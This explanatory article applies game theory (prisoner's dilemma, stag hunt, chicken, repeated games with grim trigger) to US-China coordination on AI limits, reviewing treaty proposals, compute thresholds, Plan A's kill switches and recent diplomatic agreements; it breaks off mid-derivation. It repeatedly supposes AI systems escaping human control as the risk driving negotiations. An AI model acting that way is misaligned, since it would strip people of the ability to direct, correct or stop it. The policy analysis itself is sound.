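# International coordination on AI standards and treaties, and the game theory behind it

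## Basic terms of game theory and of AI agreements

International coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt by governments to manage the technology together through shared standards, declarations and treaties. The hardest question is whether the United States and China could agree to slow AI development when each fears what the other would do with a lead. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought such a sweeping agreement unlikely and saw more of an opening for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Days later the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A dialogue does not itself limit AI development. To study whether two rivals could agree on limits and then keep to them,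 researchers usually use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

Many proposals for a limit concern compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, is the danger that gives both governments a reason to talk. Researchers worry about it most with superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all intellectual work. Diplomats now use the word more loosely. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology in general "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting with little supervision. Racing means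 developing AI as fast as possible and spending less on safety. Pacing means deliberately developing it more slowly than possible, or stopping for a while, so that safety work can keep up.

The method comes from the Cold War. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that even enemies share some military interests, such as avoiding an accidental war and spending less on the arms competition. In *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), Michael Krepon called their definition of arms control the most widely used. Schelling made the same point in game-theoretic terms in *The Future of Arms Control* (1961), where he argued that military preparations, and even war, are nonzero-sum. This means that one side's gain need not be the other's loss, which gives the two sides something to negotiate about.

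### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A game has players, here two governments, and each player has a set of choices. A strategy is a complete plan of what to choose in every possible situation. In a game with one move, the strategy is just that move. A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for one player, and it reflects everything the player cares about, including safety. Axelrod (2000) adds that the analyst must state how the players make their choices. Analysts usually assume that each player picks whatever gives it the highest payoff.

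People make mistakes even in the seemingly simple step of listing the outcomes. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) reproduces a 1903 British army memo about whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo describes what would follow if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built. It recommends building, but leaves out the case in which neither country built.

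Two players with two choices each can produce four outcomes. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the payoff to the United States and the second is the payoff to China. Pacing counts as cooperating and racing as defecting.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States paces | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| United States races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Four payoffs define any symmetric game of this size. A player gets T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, and S (sucker) for cooperating against a defector. Here T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. A game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S.

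If China paces, the United States gets 3 for pacing and 5 for racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 for pacing and 1 for racing. Racing is better either way, which makes it a dominant strategy, and since the table is symmetric, the same holds for China. Both therefore race and get 1 each, though both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both paced. This outcome is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that the argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs. A promise to pace does not help if the payoffs stay the same.

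*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a military example in which a defence minister negotiates with a rival over limits on autonomous weapons. If both sides accept limits, they keep rough parity. If one side builds while the other holds back, the builder gains a decisive edge. If both build, the resulting arms race is worse for each than mutual limits, but better than holding back alone.

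### Stag hunt, chicken and coordination

Small changes in the order of the four payoffs produce quite different games. If the top two are swapped, so that R = 5 and T = 3, mutual cooperation becomes each side's best outcome.

| Stag hunt | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States paces | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. There are now two equilibria, since the best reply to pacing is pacing and the best reply to racing is racing. Which choice is better depends on how much each player trusts the other to pace. If p is the probability that China paces, pacing gives the United States 5p on average and racing gives it 3p + (1 − p), so pacing is better when p is above one third. Other stag hunts require more trust.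 In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, a shared stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing, so hunting the stag is better only if the other hunter is more than three quarters likely to do the same. Two players who both want the stag can therefore easily end up with hares without either having miscalculated.

In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst result for both. The payoffs are ordered T > R > S > P.

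| Chicken | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States paces | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| United States races | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

This order fits a race that would end in catastrophe if both sides raced, an outcome worse for each than falling behind. Neither choice is dominant, because each side does best to race if its rival paces and to pace if its rival races. In two of the three equilibria, one side races while the other paces, and each side prefers the equilibrium in which it races. In the third, both randomise. With these numbers, each side races with probability two thirds, so the probability that both race and cause the catastrophe is four ninths.

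The last game is about matching choices. Suppose two countries need a common test for dangerous AI systems, and each wants the world to use its own. Cooperating now means adopting the other side's test, and defecting means insisting on one's own.

| Coordination game | China adopts the US test | China insists on its own |
|---|---|---|
| United States adopts the Chinese test | 0, 0 | 3, 5 |
| United States insists on its own | 5, 3 | 1, 1 |

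Game theorists often call this version the battle of the sexes, and its payoffs are ordered T > S > P > R. If both sides insist on their preferred test, they end up with incompatible tests. If both give way, the tests still do not match, and each side is stuck with the one it did not want. The two equilibria are the outcomes where both use the same test. The sides disagree over which test to use, but neither gains by leaving it once they have settled on one, which makes this a much easier problem than the prisoner's dilemma.

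Cobben and colleagues describe capability races as a prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship as chicken, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and standard-setting as a coordination game. There is disagreement over which of these games describes AI development as a whole.

### What moves the payoffs

Rival states can end up in the worse games even if neither wants to attack. Jervis explains this with the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. In his example, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet large enough for that could also raid another country's coast or cut off its colonies. Good intentions did not remove the problem, and leaders could not bind their successors to them.

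The payoffs can change, though, and Jervis argues that cooperation becomes more likely when R or S rises, when T or P falls, or when each side has more reason to expect the other to cooperate. He gave most weight to S, the payoff to a side that cooperates and is cheated. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong powers all around it and could not wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs. The American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb was also about S. Opponents thought the country could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe. Jervis thought the best arrangement was one in which a state could survive being cheated but would suffer heavily in the long run if cooperation broke down altogether.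 He also expected the dilemma to ease when defence has the advantage over attack, and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones.

### Repetition

In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, an American military research institute, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma one hundred times. The colleagues did not defect in every round. The mathematician John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, commented that this proved nothing about a single round, because players in a repeated game can reward and punish each other for earlier moves.

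The effect can be worked out exactly. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a player puts on the next round compared with this one. It is low if the player is impatient, and it is also low if the rivalry may end before the next round comes. Now suppose that both sides follow a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until the other side defects, then defect for ever. A player who goes on cooperating gets

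R + wR + w²R + … = R/(1 − w).

A player who defects gets T once and P in every round after that:

T + wP + w²P + … = T + wP/(1 − w).

Cooperating is at least as good when

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the payoffs that the University of Georgia's *Repeated Games* also uses, w must be at least 2/4, or 0.5. The defector gains 2 in the round of betrayal and loses 2 in every later round, so each round must count at least half as much as the one before. Magazinnik's *Repeated Games* applies the same formula to free trade, where a country that breaks the agreement sets off a lasting trade war. There, T = 12, R = 10 and P = 4, so a w of 0.25 is enough.

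Defecting in every round is still an equilibrium, so repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Under grim trigger, one mistake or false alarm ends cooperation permanently. A milder rule suspends cooperation for a fixed number of rounds and then resumes it, but it deters less. With the numbers above, a two-round suspension deters defection only if the weight is at least about 0.62, and a one-round suspension does not deter it at any weight below 1. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move, also punishes defection without giving up on cooperation permanently.

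S, the payoff for being the only cooperator, drops out of the formula even though Jervis emphasized it. This happens because the calculation assumes that the other side is following the same strategy. If a side doubts that, S matters again. The calculation also assumes that each side sees what the other did before the next round begins.

In theory, two sides won't cooperate at all if they know which round is the last. Both will defect in that round because nothing comes after it. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In practice, people mostly cooperate in long games of fixed length until near the end. The theory is still a problem for AI agreements, because the round in which one side gains a decisive advantage (a lead large enough to dominate its rivals) could be the last.

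Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane applied this reasoning to international politics in *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985). "Anarchy" here means only that no authority stands above national governments. They argued that cooperation depends on how far the players' interests overlap, how much the future matters to them, and how many players there are. They also argued that international institutions help partly by supplying information about who has kept their word.

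### Standards, declarations and treaties

A standard is an agreed technical or management specification, for example a procedure for testing a model or a list of the records that a developer must keep. Following it is usually voluntary, unless a law or a large buyer requires it. A political declaration is a public statement of what governments believe or intend, with no legal force. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping made a political commitment of this sort when they agreed that humans should stay in the loop on major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law.

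*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) argued that states cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises, because they cannot hand final control over their conduct to a higher authority. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it, and no court could have stopped either country. An agreement between great powers therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it even though no one can compel them to.

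The effect of signing an agreement depends on the game. In a coordination game, a published standard may be enough, because everyone then knows which match to expect. In a stag hunt, a declaration can help if the other side believes it, but a government that secretly means to race also has a reason to sign a declaration in favour of pacing. With the payoffs in the stag hunt table, it gets 3 if its rival paces and only 1 if its rival races. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a declaration has no effect. A treaty can have one, but only by changing the game, for instance through penalties that bring T below R or inspections that reveal a defection early enough for the other side to respond.

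## Agreements proposed and agreements reached

The mildest proposals for international agreements on AI would have governments share information. Others would have them hold developers to common safety rules, cap or pause development, or hand the most advanced work to a joint laboratory. Governments have so far agreed mostly to measures at the milder end of this range.

### Sharing information

The best-known example is the *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government commissioned and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired. Contributors from 33 countries worked on the January 2025 edition. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the case for more work of this kind. It cites Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis, who point out that shared scientific understanding came before political progress on climate change and biodiversity.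 Pouget and Dennis want a UN panel to report on AI's benefits as well as its risks, so that more countries take part.

Any country can join an arrangement like this. There are no inspections, and a government that withholds its findings faces no penalty. Sharing information doesn't change the payoffs, but it can correct governments' beliefs about them. If both sides learn that a race is more likely to end in loss of control than they had thought, a game they took for a prisoner's dilemma may turn out to be chicken.

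### Common safety rules

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would not restrict most AI. Developers would have to submit to audits if they wanted to train a model with more than a set amount of compute. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

Auditors would test the model for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping someone acquire weapons. They would check whether thieves could steal its weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the finished model. They would also look at how the company handles risk. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already does this at nuclear plants by reading the procedures and interviewing staff about their attitudes to safety.

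Testing is the weak point. Britain's institute has said that its own evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Small changes to the wording of a test can change the result, and no one can list in advance every way a system might cause harm. Luca Righetti adds that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, since a model that can answer biology questions may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. He would prefer tests that would convince any policymaker, such as a randomised trial with non-experts. Hong and colleagues ran a trial along these lines with 153 novices in a real laboratory, and reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) that AI help made no significant difference to completing a core set of tasks.

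Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require developers to prove that a system is safe, and they accept that no developer can yet explain how its systems reach their conclusions. When the evidence is unclear, as it usually is at present, a treaty with this rule would stop development, whereas one that required the institutes to prove danger would let it continue.

The institutes would also have to trust one another's results, because a government may not let foreigners run the tests that need the deepest access to a model. Of the two main rivals, China would rely on American tests of American models, and the United States on Chinese tests of Chinese ones. At the time of the review, China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that did similar work between them.

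Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an International AI Organisation should certify countries instead of companies. It would set standards and check whether each government enforced them. To keep its certificate, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. A government that let its companies ignore the rules could therefore lose export markets, a penalty that does not depend on a world police force.

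José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas favour a framework convention, a treaty that sets out general duties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. The UN's climate convention works this way. Countries can join before the hard technical questions are settled, and Villalobos and Maas would encourage them to join by offering market access and a share of AI's benefits. The risk is that those questions stay unsettled. They suggest deciding at the start which protocols to negotiate, when to negotiate each, and how to verify compliance.

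### Caps and pauses

Most proposals measure an AI system by the compute used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Compute is a rough guide to ability, and it is a practical measure because chips are physical objects that come from a small number of suppliers. The proposed thresholds at which international rules would begin differ by up to a factor of ten thousand. Miotti and Wasil's draft UN treaty sets the threshold at 10²¹ FLOP, Tolga Bilge's draft treaty at 10²³, Trager and colleagues at 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI at 10²⁵. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above all four thresholds.

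A fixed compute threshold also becomes looser over time, because developers learn to get the same capability from less compute. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think it might need revising every couple of months, which is very fast for a treaty.

PauseAI (2024) wants a global pause, agreed at a summit and written into a treaty that sets up an international safety agency. The group urges the United States to pause at once, but concedes that no country or company will risk its competitive position for long if others carry on. The United States and China therefore have to join the agreement from the start, with the EU next.

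In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The statement does not say who would decide whether that consensus existed, or what would happen to a country that ignored the ban.

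A month later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provided a full draft text for such a ban. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and forbids research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using today's AI. The ban might last for decades. In the conference version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) say that the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that new methods of building AI could weaken it. They also say that the political will does not yet exist. The 2025 text warns that inspections could leak sensitive information and that industry and financial markets would suffer.

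### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a pause is a story, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the AI race ends badly. In *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments act in time. The group calls this scenario Plan A because it is a recommendation, though *Introducing Plan A* (2026) also calls it a wish list.

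In the scenario, AI becomes the central issue of the 2028 American election, and the two governments reach an agreement in 2029. They hold AI at about the level of the best human experts from 2030 to 2035, then pause until 2040 to work on safety before allowing superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The group's forecasts have since moved earlier than this timetable. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that happens, an agreement in 2029 would come too late to hold AI at the level of human experts, as it does in the scenario.

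The agreement starts with the United States and China, and later includes every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. Each government regulates its own companies and the other governments check its compliance, with no world regulator. Governments track chips and license the data centres that hold them. Each side sends auditors to the other's data centres and installs devices there that enforce the limits on training. Developers publish their research, so that no company can hide a dangerous discovery.

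According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. The first verification hardware would cost some billions of dollars and add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. A secret project using smuggled chips would fall behind the open ones.

Unusually, if a breach causes the agreement to collapse, the compute built since it began is destroyed. Each side could have a kill switch for the other's new data centres. Alternatively, the data centres could be built in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. This is meant to lower T, the temptation to defect, because a government that breaks the agreement loses the newest machines it would have raced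 with. The kill switches do not cover compute built before the agreement.

The plan has critics on both sides. Semafor reports that AI accelerationists, who want development to go as fast as possible, dismiss the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo replied that his group does not oppose growth, but that nobody gets the benefits without first avoiding the risks. Critics on the other side object that governments able to agree on the plan could instead dismantle much of the chip supply chain, which would leave far less compute for a new race if the agreement failed.

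### Calls for pacing from inside the industry

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the American government. They asked it to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. This is a smaller request than a pause, because it leaves open when governments would use the tools.

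Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September 2026, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and from Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed a law that would require the leading developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators working inside their laboratories. The government could block a risky training run. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

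These are domestic rules, so they would bind only companies under that government's control. The government could enforce them through ordinary legal compulsion, which no treaty between great powers has. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project's median estimate was that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which suggests that one company slowing down alone gains very little time.

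### Building together

Some proposals would end competition over the most advanced AI by allowing only one organization to develop it. In Miotti and Wasil's version, only a Multinational AGI Consortium could train models above 10²⁴ FLOP (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking). Bilge's proposal would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, which would also do safety research. It would ban training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP altogether. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues set their limits by risk instead of compute. A joint laboratory would do the work that exceeds a tolerable level of risk, and nobody could do work that exceeds an unacceptable level until adequate safeguards existed.

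Such an arrangement has to include every country with enough chips to build a rival system, and inspectors have to watch for large training runs anywhere else. Members share in the results, so a country that gives up its own programme still gets something in return. This raises R, the payoff for mutual cooperation. But the leading country has the most to give up, and the arrangement puts very advanced technology in one place, where a member could try to steal it or take it over.

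### What governments have agreed

Scholefield and colleagues describe the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. The convention enters into force only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council.

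The convention asks governments to make sure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments can choose how far to bind private companies directly and how far to use other measures. They must consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but the convention itself bans none. Each party reports to the others on what it has done. National defence is outside the convention's scope, and a government need not apply it to activities that protect national security, so it would not slow a race between two governments that regard AI as a matter of national security.

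The government AI institutes formed an international network in November 2024. Its ten founding members included the United States, Britain, the EU and Japan, but not China. Its members work on common testing methods, and the British and American institutes have jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would build on this network, but the network has no power to make a company hand over a model or to stop anyone's training run.

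In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments at the United Nations promised a scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly created the panel and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025. Secretary-General António Guterres wants to go much further. On 23 November 2026, he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

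Two weeks earlier, on 9 November, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", which lets each signatory decide when testing is appropriate. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the text has no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

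British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use his country's presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to seek another declaration, the "Manchester Compact", in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Unlike the Paris Call, the G20 includes both the United States and China. But the United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

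### The dialogue between the United States and China

The Chinese and US governments first discussed AI in this format during trade talks in the United States in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), which cites the Chinese commerce ministry. Days later, during Xi's state visit, they made the dialogue official. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) says the two sides will use the dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November. It says they also agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents.

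Berkowitz reports that some observers have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". A government that can explain an accident quickly may keep a false alarm from ending cooperation. But the White House did not define what counts as an incident. By mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

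On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in control of them. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

It is unclear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The main result on AI was the commitment on military decisions.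 Bessent's account of it the next day, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention a separate session of the dialogue, agreed tests or rules for the incident channel.

Bessent gave two versions of the military commitment. The first would require human involvement in any military decision that AI makes. The second would require it only when a major military operation begins, which is much weaker, because a commander could approve an operation and then let a machine choose each target. Either version goes further than the November 2024 agreement, in which Joe Biden and Xi said only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

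Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Competition between the two countries has continued. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the American government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

### The case against binding rules

The Trump administration's main objection is that rules would make the United States lose its lead. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails for this reason. Bessent argues that the lead also protects the country, because American laboratories need to stay ahead of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. This is a claim about S, the payoff for being the only one to hold back, much like the case for a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb.

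The objection is strong against the United States slowing down alone, but weaker against a limit that also binds China, because such a limit could preserve the American lead. Whether it would depends on whether the United States could detect Chinese cheating in time to respond.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, supports talks with China but says that they must not "drift toward global governance", and he rejects what he calls a "globalist scheme of control". Better verification would not resolve his objection, which is to being governed from outside. Plan A partly addresses this objection by leaving each government in charge of its own companies, but under the plan the United States would also let a rival install equipment in American data centres. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules that he said could constrain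 AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with US-China dialogue alongside it (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). The two governments therefore disagree about where any wider rules should come from.

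Other critics doubt the companies' motives. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. The objection is serious because large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones. A high compute threshold would reduce the problem by exempting small developers, but it would not help a well-funded newcomer.

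Some researchers who support international cooperation think a treaty is the wrong goal for now. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick cite geopolitical competition, the different approaches of the United States, China and the EU, and the time it takes to negotiate and ratify treaties. They would start with non-binding agreements and declarations, with different countries joining different groups, and hope that treaties follow. Their forecast of what governments would accept has held up well so far. That doesn't settle whether declarations will lead to treaties, and if the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts are close to right, there may be little time for that to happen.

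### Limits, inspection and penalties

The table compares two of the proposals with the main texts that governments have agreed.

| Text | Status | Limit | Inspection | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Proposed in 2025 | Approval needed above a compute threshold | Audits under a network of government institutes | Institutes can pause development |
| Plan A | Proposed in 2026 | AI held at expert level, then a pause | Rival auditors and devices in data centres | Destruction of new compute |
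| Council of Europe convention | Open for signature since 2024 | None on development | Parties report on themselves | Negotiation |
| Paris Call | Signed in November 2026 | None | Outside testing "where appropriate" | None |
| US-China dialogue and channel | Agreed in September 2026 | None | None | None |
| US-China military commitment | Announced in November 2026 | Human involvement in major military operations | None | None |

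The Council of Europe convention restricts how governments use AI, but not in national defence. The US-China commitment covers major military operations, but neither side can check whether the other is keeping it. None of the agreed texts limits how powerful a system anyone may build.

The European Union's AI Act is the closest thing to a binding international rule with penalties. It requires the developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to assess and reduce the model's risks. The European Commission can demand information, examine the model and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. American and Chinese companies must comply to sell in the EU. The EU can enforce the Act because its 27 members had already accepted a common authority backed by courts, but there is no such authority over the United States and China.

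## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

The AI race between the United States and China is a prisoner's dilemma if both governments see little risk of losing control of the AI they build. Each then does better by racing whatever the other does, which is what people who think a pause is impossible usually assume. If both governments think the risk is high enough, the race becomes a stag hunt, in which each does better by pausing if the other pauses and by racing if the other races. How high the risk must be depends on the payoffs.

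### The case for the dilemma

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma in 2024. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay that disagrees with him, quotes the central passage. Aschenbrenner thought that any two governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to worry about its safety would also see that economic and military dominance was at stake. A country that fell a few months behind might never catch up. He therefore expected any arms control agreement to be unstable, because "breakout", secretly advancing while the other side keeps to the limits, would be too easy and too tempting.

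The essay also quotes Hunter Ash, who contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence depends on countries being able to build weapons without firing them. If safety researchers are right about superintelligence, building it is the same as using it, so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the argument in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that spends less on reducing risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so gets A, and the second gets a smaller amount B, which is still positive because that country can adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's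 chance drops below one half, to x. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c, which represents the harm from misuse, war and loss of control.

Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline. A country that does the same can expect 0.5A + 0.5B, and a country that accelerates can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Accelerating is better when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the extra chance of being first, multiplied by how much better it is to be first than second. If the rival accelerates, the best reply is always to accelerate too, because both countries will pay c anyway. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when the inequality holds and a stag hunt when it is reversed. (Abraham and colleagues call the second case a coordination game.)

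For example, if A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the left side is 2. If c is 1, a country gets 7 for accelerating alone and 6 if both keep to the baseline, so it is tempted to cheat. If c is 3, it gets only 5 for accelerating alone, so it is no longer tempted.

The model assumes that the cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country never has a reason to slow down because its rival is racing. This assumption rules out a game of chicken in all realistic cases. Abraham and colleagues list it among those that later work could change.

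They also let the game run over many rounds. In each round there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive, in which case both countries collect the returns from ordinary progress in AI. If those returns are the same at either pace, and both countries follow grim trigger, their condition for cooperation reduces to

c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B).

The temptation is now multiplied by 1 − p, the chance that AGI arrives in the round when a country cheats. If it does not arrive, the rival accelerates too, and the cheating country loses its advantage but still faces the cost. With the numbers above and c = 1, the single-round game is a prisoner's dilemma, but cooperation holds over repeated rounds if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below one half. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore depends on breakout being fast compared with the other side's response.

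Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma over relative power. Each country's payoff is its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the rivalry between them. Safety work slows the growth of capability, so a country that does it always lowers its own payoff. Racing is therefore the dominant strategy, but leaving safety out of the payoff all but guarantees that result.

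The formula doesn't always give a prisoner's dilemma, either. Suppose a country reaches capability 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. If ψ is 0.5, each country gets 1 when both race and 0.5 when both pause, so both prefer the race, which is called deadlock. If ψ is 2, each gets −2 when both race and −1 when both pause, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. In general, it is a prisoner's dilemma only if ψ is above 1, meaning that each country minds its rival's gain more than it values an equal gain of its own. Catalini and colleagues count misalignment when they judge the outcome for the world, but they leave it out of each country's payoff on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misalignment a later one. Governments may think this way, but one that worried about losing control of AI would have different payoffs, and so would be playing a different game.

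### How much risk makes a pause possible

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* includes loss of control in the payoffs. A side gets W if it wins the race and keeps control of its AI, and −W if its rival does. If the winner loses control of its AI, both sides get −D. If nobody builds superintelligence, both get 0. Let q be the probability that the winner loses control.

A country that builds while its rival pauses is certain to get there first, so it can expect (1 − q)W − qD. If it pauses as well, it gets 0. Building is better only when (1 − q)W is greater than qD, which means

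q < W/(W + D).

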